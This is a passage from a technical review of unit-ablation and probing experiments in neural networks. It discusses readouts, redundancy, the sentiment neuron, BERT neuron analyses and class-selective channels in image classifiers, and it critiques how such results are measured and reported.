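where the *x*ₚ are its inputs, the *w*ₚ are their weights, *b* is a constant called the bias, and σ is the activation function. Deleting the outgoing weights is equivalent to clamping the activity to zero. Deleting the incoming weights leaves σ(*b*) instead. If *b* is 0.8 and σ merely sets negative values to zero, the "removed" neuron sends out 0.8 for every input. With a sigmoid activation function, which runs from 0 to 1, it would send out 0.5 even if the researcher also deleted the bias. Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by changing activities and leaving all weights alone.

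### Three readouts

The right-hand column of the sixteen-unit table is the same for every ablation because a probe retrained after the removal does not have to use the replacement value. A retrained probe therefore comes closest to measuring the information in the remaining units, but it gives only a lower limit on that information. For example, a linear probe would score no better than chance on a parity code even with every unit intact.

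Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used a fixed probe, a retrained probe and the network's own output to study translation networks. They trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from a network's neurons, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and kept only the top or bottom tenth. For English, the accuracies were:

| Neurons kept | Fixed probe, others set to zero | Retrained probe |
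|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

When only the lowest-ranked tenth of units is kept, the fixed probe does very poorly, but the retrained probe reaches 80.6% accuracy. Some of the fixed probe's failure must come from zeroing nine tenths of its inputs at once, which would disrupt almost any weighted sum. The retrained probe's score is still below the 91.6% obtained by giving each word its most frequent part of speech, which is a much better baseline for this feature than random guessing. The retrained probe might therefore be using traces of word identity, with little information about grammar.

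To test how removing neurons affects the network's own output, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely they matched neurons in independently trained networks. Zeroing the top 50 lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, a measure of overlap with human translations, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech probe did less damage than using the cross-network order, so the neurons that are best for labeling parts of speech are evidently not the ones that matter most for translation.

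With a fixed readout, a unit can also seem informative because its usual activity is far from the value that replaces it. In *Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to locate a rat from the activity of 63 neurons in its hippocampus, then zeroed one neuron at a time without retraining. Zeroing the most influential neuron raised the mean error from 12.5 cm to 14.7 cm. That neuron had no clear preference for any location, but it fired four times as fast as any other. Across neurons, influence rose with firing rate (a rank correlation of 0.50) and was almost unrelated to a standard measure of spatial information (−0.09). The fast-firing neuron may still carry useful information in combination with others. Retraining the decoder without it, or adding random controls with similar firing rates, would distinguish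 that possibility from an effect of the replacement value.

When probes are retrained, comparisons between sets of neurons are meaningful only if they use the same type of probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested two probes with three rankings of the neurons in multilingual BERT, the same rankings reversed, and a random order. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, the best neurons beat random ones and random ones beat the worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with random or even reversed rankings than the other could with its own top neurons.

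Antverg and Belinkov also gave each word a random label and trained the probes to predict it. A probe that does well on this *control task* can memorize words, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the neurons represent grammar. By this test, the probe that was usually more accurate was also more prone to memorizing.

### Removing more than one unit

Single-unit ablation restores each unit before removing the next, so a layer of 1,000 units needs 1,000 tests. It also can't detect units that duplicate each other's information. Amjad and colleagues preferred *cumulative ablation* for this reason. This method removes units one after another without restoring them and plots accuracy against the number removed, usually from the top of a ranking down, from the bottom up, and in random order.

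Accuracy depends strongly on the order in which units are removed. In the sixteen-unit code with a refitted readout, removing the best unit and then fourteen of the others leaves 60% accuracy, while removing the fifteen weaker units instead leaves 84%. Morcos and colleagues averaged over ten random orders and summarized each accuracy curve by the area under it, which is large if accuracy stays high until most units are removed. Such a curve describes the layer's general tolerance but gives little information about the best unit, because a random order usually removes many others before it. With a fixed readout, the harm done by replacement values also accumulates as more units are removed.

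A *greedy* curve comes from recalculating the ranking after every step and removing whichever unit would now do the most damage. This accounts for the units already removed, but it can still miss the most damaging combination. Suppose a layer consists of two exact copies of a unit with separation 2 and an independent unit with separation 1. Accuracy starts at 86.8%. Greedy removal takes the independent unit first, because removing either copy alone would not lower accuracy, and then takes one of the copies, which leaves accuracy at 84.1%. Removing both copies instead would have left it at 69.1%.

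Testing every combination of units would find the most damaging one to remove, but 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the most informative set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. One of their rankings is greedy, adding the neuron that helps most at each step, and is guaranteed to be optimal only for a set of one. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many joint removals, are an alternative that requires more computation.

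### Losses that accuracy hides

Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right, so it can miss large changes in a network whose correct answers usually win by a wide margin. In the version of the sixteen-unit code with doubled separations, for example, removing the best unit lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points but raises errors roughly tenfold. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, saw a related pattern in networks that controlled simulated robot arms. Zeroing one channel barely affected the networks controlling the easier arm. The effects varied most where performance was already poor, and some ablations improved it.

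*Log-loss* is more sensitive because it uses the probability *q* that the readout gives to the correct answer, averaging −log₂ *q* over the test inputs. If an ablation lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.60 in a two-way choice, the answer stays correct, but the log-loss rises from 0.01 to 0.74 bits. *KL divergence* compares the intact network's probabilities *p* with the ablated network's probabilities *q* for every possible answer *y*:

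$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

In this case, the measure is 0.66 bits. It can be computed without correct labels, but without them it can't show whether removing the unit helped or did harm. Log-loss can show this, but it may also rise because a fixed readout has become overconfident, even when no further information has been lost.

An average over classes can hide losses too. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit from an image classifier has little effect on overall accuracy, but found that it can significantly reduce accuracy for particular classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit could halve accuracy for one class, from 80% to 40%, and lower overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

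### What to report

For readers to judge what a small loss means, a report of a removal experiment should state:

- the feature, the layer and the measure that ranked the units;
- which inputs served for ranking, fitting and testing;
- the replacement value, and whether the researcher changed activities or weights;
- the readout, and for a retrained probe its type and penalty;
- the top unit's accuracy alone, the intact and residual accuracy of the whole layer, and the accuracy of guessing or of a better simple rule;
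- the losses from removing random units of the same layer;
- the number of networks and how much the results varied among them;
- log-loss or KL divergence, and the results for each class.

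## Decoding experiments: reading the feature from the units that remain

The best-known informative unit tracks sentiment, although its network was trained only to predict text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with a single layer of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processes text one character at a time and updates its activity after each one. The researchers then ran the network on labeled reviews, recorded the layer's activity after the last character of each, and trained a linear probe on that activity to separate favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. On single sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8% accuracy, above the previous record of 90.2%.

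Because an L1 penalty, which favors probes that use few units, had worked well when labeled examples were scarce, Radford and colleagues inspected the units' contributions to the probe. They found one unit with two clearly separate ranges of activity, one for favorable reviews and one for unfavorable reviews. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of full-length film reviews from the IMDB website, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at 1 during text generation, the network wrote favorable reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote mostly unfavorable ones.

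Radford and colleagues inferred from the gap of 0.58 points that a single number represents almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But if *A* is the activity of the "sentiment neuron", as the unit came to be known, and *B* is the activity of all the other units, the gap reflects only *I*(*F*;*B*|*A*), the information the others add once the neuron's activity is known. If the other units duplicate the neuron's information, this quantity is close to zero even though *I*(*F*;*B*) is large. To conclude that no other units carry information about sentiment, one would also have to show that *I*(*F*;*B*) is small.

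### The sentiment neuron removed

Donnelly and Roegiest ran the missing test in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). Using the network weights that Radford and colleagues had released, they deleted the sentiment neuron from the recorded activity and trained a new probe on the other 4,095 units. In the table, SST and MR are collections of sentences from film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

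| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three of the datasets and raised it by 0.11 points on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders classification on SST, but the gain there amounts to about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000.

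The losses are much smaller than they would be if the neuron and the other units had independent noise, as in the sixteen-unit code. Under that assumption, the accuracies of the neuron alone and of the whole layer imply that the other units would reach about 76% on SST and 65% on IMDB. They reached about 92% on both. The other units must therefore carry much the same information as the neuron, and they probably make many of the same mistakes.

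Part of this overlap may arise because the network is recurrent, so the activity at each character affects every unit's activity at the next. By the end of a long review, the neuron had influenced the other 4,095 units hundreds of times. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it only from the final activity that they gave to the probe. Their result shows that the other units' final activity contains sentiment information, but the network might have needed the neuron to work out the sentiment. Testing that would require clamping the neuron from the first character onward.

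Donnelly and Roegiest also removed each of the 4,096 units in turn, training a new probe each time. Accuracy on SST was highest, at 92.15%, when they removed a unit that did only slightly better than chance by itself. They concluded that some units hinder the probe. A simpler explanation is luck, since the gain amounts to about seven more sentences classified correctly and is the largest of 4,096 results. Removing several such units together did not improve accuracy substantially.

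Probes on single units turned up a few others that rivaled the sentiment neuron. Two further tests showed that sentiment is not confined to a handful of near-duplicate detectors, which would have explained the small loss as well as a pattern over thousands of units. In the first, Donnelly and Roegiest removed units cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest weights in the full probe. Accuracy on SST stayed above the sentiment neuron's score until only about 100 units were left. In the second, they drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a probe on each. Most of these probes did better than the sentiment neuron, whose score lay in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the neuron by chance, so its presence can't explain the result.

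The comparison also shows that the neuron is unusual, since it takes dozens of ordinary units to match it. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a similar neuron appeared with its sign reversed, so the original was not unique to one training run. Sentiment in this network is both concentrated in one unit and available from many others, so it has no obvious place on a scale from "local" to "distributed".

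The readout tolerated the loss of a unit but was not robust to a small change in the input. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered the accuracy of the probe on all 4,096 units from 91.8% to 52.2%. The layer's activity at the end of a sentence depends heavily on the last few words, and the extra word affected the whole layer at once. A probe on the average activity over the whole sentence started lower, at 88.0%, but the added word did not reduce its accuracy.

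### Place-like units in image classifiers

A removal experiment can also target a whole class of units that look specialized. In the brain, *place cells* fire mainly when an animal is in a particular spot, *head-direction cells* when it faces a particular way, and *border cells* when it is near a wall. Neuroscientists commonly regard these cells as the basis of navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for similar units in networks trained only to recognize objects, mainly the convolutional network VGG-16.

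The researchers placed a virtual agent in a simulated laboratory room, where it could stand at 289 points on a square grid and look in 24 directions from each. The network processed each view, and a linear regression predicted the agent's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall from one layer's activity. They fitted the regression on views from a sample of the points and tested it on the others. When they used 30% of the points for fitting, it did much better than random guesses or a constant guess such as the center of the area.

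The researchers then scored every unit by criteria adapted from neuroscience:

- For place-like units, they counted the compact regions of the floor where the unit was active and measured its peak activity there.
- For direction-like units, they drew an arrow for each of the 24 headings, with a length proportional to the unit's average activity, and measured the length of the arrows' average.
- For border-like units, they compared activity near each wall with activity in the middle.

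Many units met at least one criterion, and most of those met more than one. Luo and colleagues removed a growing share of the top-scoring units of each kind and refitted the regression each time. Location error stayed nearly level even after they removed a large proportion of the place-like units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. The results for heading and wall distance were similar.

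These scores measure how closely a unit resembles a known cell type, not how much it contributes to decoding. When Luo and colleagues removed the units with the largest regression coefficients, the error rose markedly, far more than after random removals. Some location information survived even then, so the layer does spread it across many units. But removing the place-like units had little effect partly because the regression relied more on other units.

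Surprisingly, networks with random weights also contained place-, direction- and border-like units, and location could be decoded from these networks with much less error than guessing. Decoding was less accurate from the untrained VGG-16 than from the trained one, however. The untrained networks likely worked because an untrained layer mixes the pixels in thousands of arbitrary ways, and many of those mixtures retain some information about the camera's location. A feature can therefore be readable from many units without any training, so an untrained network of the same design is a useful control in any decoding experiment.

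The reviews that eLife published with the preprint were divided. One reviewer suspected that the walls of the virtual room were so distinctively patterned that simple edge detectors could identify the location, and pointed out that real place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when an image classifier would receive no useful input. Another found the case against cell types convincing but asked why the analysis left out grid cells, a prominent type. This reviewer also wondered whether fitting a regression to locations had in effect turned the classifier into a navigation system. The third objected that units selective for place regardless of heading, the closest match to real place cells, were a small minority, and that the supposed border cells might just respond to a wall seen from a certain angle.

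Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model against which to test claims about special cell types, not a model of the brain. They defended linear readouts as standard practice and planned further tests with blurred images and different surroundings. The reply supports using their networks as a baseline, but it does not address the third reviewer's other objection, that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is neither surprising nor a measure of spatial cognition. The reviewer argued that to show place-like units have no special role, the researchers would have to remove them from a network that navigates. Refitting the regression shows that location can still be decoded from the remaining units, but these networks never had to use that information.

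### When a few units are enough

The opposite design keeps a few units and discards the rest. If a decoder reads the feature as well from a small subset as from the whole layer, that subset is *sufficient* for the feature. Sufficiency is a different property from robustness to losing the most informative unit, even though this design removes most of the layer instead of one unit. Four codes for a two-class feature in a layer of 1,000 units show that either property can occur without the other.

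| Code | Is some small subset sufficient? | Does accuracy survive the loss of the best unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies of a perfect unit, 998 idle units | Yes | Yes |
| One perfect unit, 999 idle units | Yes | No |
| 1,000 independent units, each with a separation of 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Parity of all 1,000 units | No | No |

In the third code, decoding from the full layer is 94.3% accurate. Removing one unit lowers accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but any 50 units together reach only 64%. In the second code, one unit does as well as the whole layer, and decoding depends entirely on it. Showing that the best subset is sufficient doesn't distinguish the first code from the second, because that subset will include the best unit in both.

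How researchers choose a subset of units matters as much as its size. If a sufficient subset leaves out the best unit, it shows that the feature can be decoded without that unit. A sufficient subset that includes the best unit doesn't show this. A random 10% of a layer's units omits the best one nine times out of ten. Two sufficient subsets with no unit in common prove that no single unit is indispensable.

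### Why viewpoint fades before identity

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, used random subsets of units to compare three features in the same layer. Their network had learned to identify faces from 5.7 million images of 58,020 people, and its top layer had 512 units. They tested it on about 22,000 images of 3,531 people, drawing 50 random subsets at each subset size, from 256 units down to 2.

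For identity, they compared pairs of images and computed the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the network's responses to two images of one person are more similar than its responses to two images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Units kept | AUC for identity |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

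It made little difference which units were used. An AUC of 0.95 is high for 3% of the layer, but it still means that, on average, 5% of pairs of different people would look more alike than a pair of images of the same person. In a search through single photographs of 3,000 strangers, about 150 would rank ahead of the right person on average. A stricter score would have shown a larger loss.

Accuracy fell sooner for the other two features. For gender, Parde and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each subset of units and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 91.1% with all 512 units and declined gradually as they removed units. For viewpoint, the camera's angle relative to the face, they fitted a linear regression. Its error was 7.35 degrees with the full layer, but with 32 units it was no better than chance, and accurate prediction required nearly half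 of the layer.

The three features differed greatly in how strongly they affected each unit. Differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's activity on average, and at least 65.7% in every unit. Gender accounted for 0.45% on average and viewpoint for 0.20%. The units were also nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of pairwise correlations below 0.17 in absolute value, so each extra unit usually added new information.

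For gender, these figures almost predict the result. A two-class feature that explains 0.45% of a unit's variance gives that unit a separation of about 0.13. If the units had equal separations and independent noise, 512 of them would reach about 94% accuracy, close to the measured 91.1%. By the same formula, 256 units would reach 86%, 64 would reach 70% and 16 would reach 61%. Gender is therefore like the third code in the last table, in which no single unit matters much but reading the feature takes many units.

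Viewpoint also accounts for less of the variation in the layer's activity than identity or gender does. Parde and colleagues described the layer by its *principal components*, which are directions ordered from most to least variation in activity. Identity lay mainly along the first 150 directions, gender between about the 150th and the 200th, and viewpoint beyond the 200th. A regression for viewpoint therefore has to combine units so that the much larger variation due to identity cancels out. With 32 units it has only 32 weights, far too few to cancel variation along some 200 stronger directions. This is probably why viewpoint needed nearly half of the layer, although the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

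The differences depend on how strong each feature is relative to everything else the same units carry. They cannot come from how many units each feature has to itself, because every unit in this layer carries all three features. They also depend to some extent on the scores, since AUC, percentage correct and error in degrees level off at different points.

The layer is highly redundant for identity, since almost any 16 units identify faces fairly well. Parde and colleagues nevertheless call the individual units non-redundant because so few of them are correlated. The layer is fault tolerant because its units together carry more than enough different information about identity, not because they duplicate one another.

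### Thousands of units in language models

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) asked how many neurons in a language model are superfluous. They pooled all 13 layers of BERT and of a similar model, XLNet, for a total of 9,984 neurons in each. They grouped neurons with correlated activity into clusters, kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons. Average accuracy over 11 tasks, from labeling parts of speech to judging sentiment, did not fall when they discarded 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's.

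Most of the discarded neurons were probably far from duplicates, so these percentages are not the share of neurons that are copies of others. The clustering used a distance of one minus the absolute correlation, with a cutoff of 0.7 for the quoted results. Two neurons could therefore share a cluster with a correlation of only about 0.3, in which case either one predicts about 9% of the variance in the other. The classifiers did not need the discarded neurons because the remaining ones, about 1,500 in BERT and 800 in XLNet, provided enough information for the tasks.

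Pooling the layers also made it easier to discard neurons. Because the layers share a residual stream, a neuron often resembles its counterpart in the next layer. With a stricter cutoff of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters drew their neurons from a single layer or from neighboring ones. Removing a layer 5 neuron from the recorded activity leaves its near-copy in layer 6, which the model computed from the intact layer 5. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show that the model could run without 85% of its neurons, or that a probe on one layer could do without 85% of that layer's neurons.

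In a second experiment, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each task and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that retained 97% of the full accuracy. In BERT, 10 neurons were enough to recognize duplicate questions and 30 to judge sentiment, but labeling parts of speech took 290 and dividing sentences into phrases took 750. For the sentence-level tasks, they had first trained the whole model on the task, so its last layers already encoded most of the answer. It is therefore not surprising that a few neurons were enough.

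*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) studied word-level tasks in four models without training them further. The table gives its results for BERT on two of these tasks. Syntactic tagging assigns each word a detailed label for its grammatical role in the sentence.

| BERT neurons available | Probe | Parts of speech | Syntactic tagging |
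|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | Original | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| Top 20% | Fixed, others set to zero | 90.2% | 75.1% |
| Random 20% | Fixed, others set to zero | 28.5% | 71.1% |
| Bottom 20% | Fixed, others set to zero | 16.9% | 59.1% |
| Top 4% | Retrained | 95.9% | not reported |
| Top 15% | Retrained | not reported | 92.4% |

As in the translation networks, zeroing accounts for part of the fixed probe's losses, since a retrained probe tagged parts of speech better with 400 neurons than a fixed one did with five times as many. Durrani and colleagues took the small gap between top and random neurons in syntactic tagging as a sign that syntactic information is more widely spread. The retrained probes support this conclusion. They needed nearly four times as many neurons for syntactic tagging as for parts of speech in BERT, and up to a third of all neurons in one of the other models.

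The spread also varied between labels within a task. The probes used few neurons for interjections and the word "to", and many for plural proper nouns. XLNet tended to have separate neurons for separate labels, while BERT used the same neurons for many labels. These comparisons rest on probe weights, which depend on the penalty. The researchers searched for penalties that separated top from bottom neurons without lowering accuracy much, so the search favored concentrated rankings.

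In a control task with random word labels, Durrani and colleagues found that larger sets of neurons also make it easier for a probe to memorize words. The probe got about 82% of the labels right with all of BERT's neurons and about 64% with the top 400. Removing one neuron would leave the probe able to memorize almost as well as before, regardless of the effect on grammatical information.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons a probe needs to read a feature. They used *sparse probes*, which may use only *k* neurons, and varied *k*. They tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features required a combination of several neurons. In middle layers, a single neuron was often enough for a higher-level feature of the context. Larger models had sparser codes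 on average. A feature that a probe can read with *k* = 1 has a nearly sufficient unit, like sentiment in the network of Radford and colleagues. But as the sentiment neuron also shows, such a probe doesn't measure how well the remaining neurons would do without the chosen one.

### Random subsets and saturated scores

When researchers choose a subset of units for its performance, it tends to include the best unit. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) instead chose a random 20% of the units in the last layer before the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They trained a linear probe on these units to sort small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was within 5 percentage points of that of a probe trained on the whole layer. They found similar results elsewhere once the subset exceeded a certain size, and named the property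 *diffused redundancy*.

Any given unit is missing from four out of five such subsets, so a probe can nearly always do without the best unit and most of the others at once. However, removing one unit could easily lower the probe's performance by less than the 5-point tolerance, even if that unit carried information that no other unit had. Diffused redundancy was lower in narrow layers, as expected if it depends on having more units than the task requires. It therefore depends partly on the chosen layer width and the difficulty of the task, as well as on how the network arranges its information.

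The most recent evidence suggests that many decoding scores reach their ceiling with too few units to reveal that arrangement. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared subsets of units with the full population, using recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex as well as artificial networks. The subsets varied in size and were chosen by six strategies. With the best strategy, scores in the recordings were close to their maximum with about 5% of the neurons.

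Two of the main scores, RSA and CKA, measure whether stimuli that produce similar activity in the full population also do so in the subset. Like most of the scores, they do not measure how often a classifier picks the right answer. Both stayed near their ceiling even for random subsets. When Bertram and colleagues chose groups of neurons with similar responses instead of neurons that covered the full range of responses, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier in one visual area fell from 0.80 to 0.20, although the similarity scores remained high. A subset of neurons with nearly identical responses can therefore preserve the broad pattern of similarities but lose the information needed to tell stimuli apart.

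Bertram and colleagues also changed the code deliberately by training 20 small networks to recognize handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed each unit to specialize in one digit. They trained another 20 without the penalty. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly and averaged a CKA score of 0.976. But a measure that compares how the units' response profiles are arranged gave 0.96 for the ordinary networks and 0.50 for the specialized ones. This difference affected accuracy on heavily blurred digits, which was 28% for the specialized networks and 32% for the ordinary ones.

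## Image classifiers: the network's own accuracy after a unit is removed

A retrained probe can adapt to a missing unit, but a network's own later layers stay fixed. Most experiments that remove units from an image classifier and measure the classifier's own accuracy date from 2018 to 2022 and used network designs that are now old. These experiments grew out of a dispute over whether the units most informative about a class are also the ones that matter for recognizing it.

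### Selective units and the damage their loss does

Morcos and colleagues tested three classifiers:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits;
- a convolutional network with 11 layers of 64 to 512 channels, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes;
- a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50), trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

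Researchers calculated a class selectivity index for every unit, which is 1 if the unit is active for only one class. They then clamped the unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss, a more sensitive measure than accuracy, increased on test images.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did very little harm. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

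Depth probably explains part of the negative correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. Early channels were less selective than late ones and did more damage when removed. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues also analyzed each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from early layers, with none in later layers, where selectivity is highest.

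The researchers repeated the tests with mutual information. It was also generally a poor predictor of damage, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

They concluded that a network may not need individually selective units to perform well, that such units may even be harmful, and that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes and cautioned that the result might not extend to other features.

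A weak correlation across thousands of units provides little evidence about any particular one. Removing units one at a time would also miss the importance of selective units that can substitute for each other. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes a test that avoids the second problem by removing many channels together. In a fully trained ResNet-50, removing channels from most to least selective lowered accuracy less than removing them in random order. Copies among the most selective channels can't explain that result, because the test would have removed the copies too. But this test, like those of Morcos and colleagues, measured performance over all classes at once.

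### What an average over 365 classes hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how removing a channel changed accuracy for each class. Their main network was AlexNet, a 2012 design, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer is active for beds. Setting this channel to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing another channel, active for waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

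The two sets of figures are consistent. If a test set has equally many images of each of *K* classes, the overall loss is the average of the class losses Δₖ:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

The youth hostel class therefore contributes 23/365 = 0.06 points to the overall loss, and the bedroom class contributes 0.04. Together they account for about half of the 0.2-point loss. The table shows how much overall accuracy falls when only one class is affected.

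| Loss for one class | 10 classes | 365 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 23 points | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 50 points | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100 points | 10.0 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Even if a network lost the ability to recognize one of 365 classes, its overall accuracy could fall by no more than 0.27 percentage points. A change that small is hard to tell from chance. If removing a unit switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong at random, overall accuracy on 73,000 test images (200 per class) would typically move by about 0.08 points, even though the removal harmed no class in particular.

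Removing any single channel in the three layers that Zhou and colleagues examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing just that channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by luck. With the same 5% of random switches, though, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 5 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain losses of more than 10. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched what the channels responded to, as with beds and waterfalls. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, chance could produce a worst-case loss of about 10 points, so a loss of that size would be much weaker evidence of real damage.

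The breakdown by class also explains the weak and negative correlations. In AlexNet, removing more selective channels did less damage overall, in agreement with the earlier finding, but more damage to the class they affected most. A selective channel mainly affects a few classes, so removing it has a large effect on accuracy for those classes and almost none on the average. Zhou and colleagues also used selectivity to predict which class a channel's removal would damage most. They trained a simple classifier on the channels of three networks, using each channel's selectivity for each class, and tested it on the channels of two others. Its predictions were correct 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

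Removing the five channels that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 percentage points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. The paper calls these channels the "most informative", but they were chosen greedily, by how much removing them reduced accuracy for the class. The experiment therefore identifies the channels the network depends on, which may differ from those that best predict the class. The same images were apparently used to choose the channels and to measure the drop in accuracy, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

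The bed channel is normally active when a bed is in view and near zero when there isn't one, so clamping it to zero also gives later layers false evidence that a bedroom has no bed. Li and Janson called this effect spoofing, and it may account for some of the 23 points that youth hostels lost. The class losses show that AlexNet's later layers rely on the channel, but other channels may still carry information about beds.

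### Twenty channels for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach to VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels in the network's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed sets of channels and measured the effect on held-out images.

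They scored each class by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of the class's images that the network recognizes and the share of other images that it correctly rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. Their main example was the ski resort class.

| Channels set to zero | Ski resort against everything else | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important to ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
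| 20 most important to ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important to ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy makes the losses look smaller than an ordinary score would. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the share of ski resorts it recognizes falls from about 63% to 28% without the four channels and to 7% without the twenty. Across classes, removing the twenty channels most important to a class left a balanced accuracy of 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

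The twenty channels also help the network recognize classes other than ski resorts. By the estimate above, the ski resort class accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.7 points of overall accuracy lost when they were removed, so the rest must come from other classes. The four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are all useful for recognizing other scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that best match a recognizable concept tend to be important to many classes. The layer's code is therefore closest to a sparse code, although the small number of channels might suggest a local one.

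The layer also contains duplicate detectors: several channels match airplanes, and several match heads. One channel, with a simple threshold, distinguishes airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, although the network was trained on labels for places, not objects. Because other channels also match airplanes, removing only the best airplane channel could do little harm, even though each is a specialized detector.

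### Units a probe can read and units the network uses

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing units that a probe can use to predict a class well stops the network from recognizing that class. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

For each class, they sorted a layer's units by selectivity, the difference between a unit's average activity for that class and for other classes, and by average activity for all images. They divided the layer into four equal bands by selectivity and each band into four by activity, which gave sixteen groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group to predict the class, and separately set the group's activity to zero to see how the network's answers changed. The damage score was the number of places the correct class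 fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

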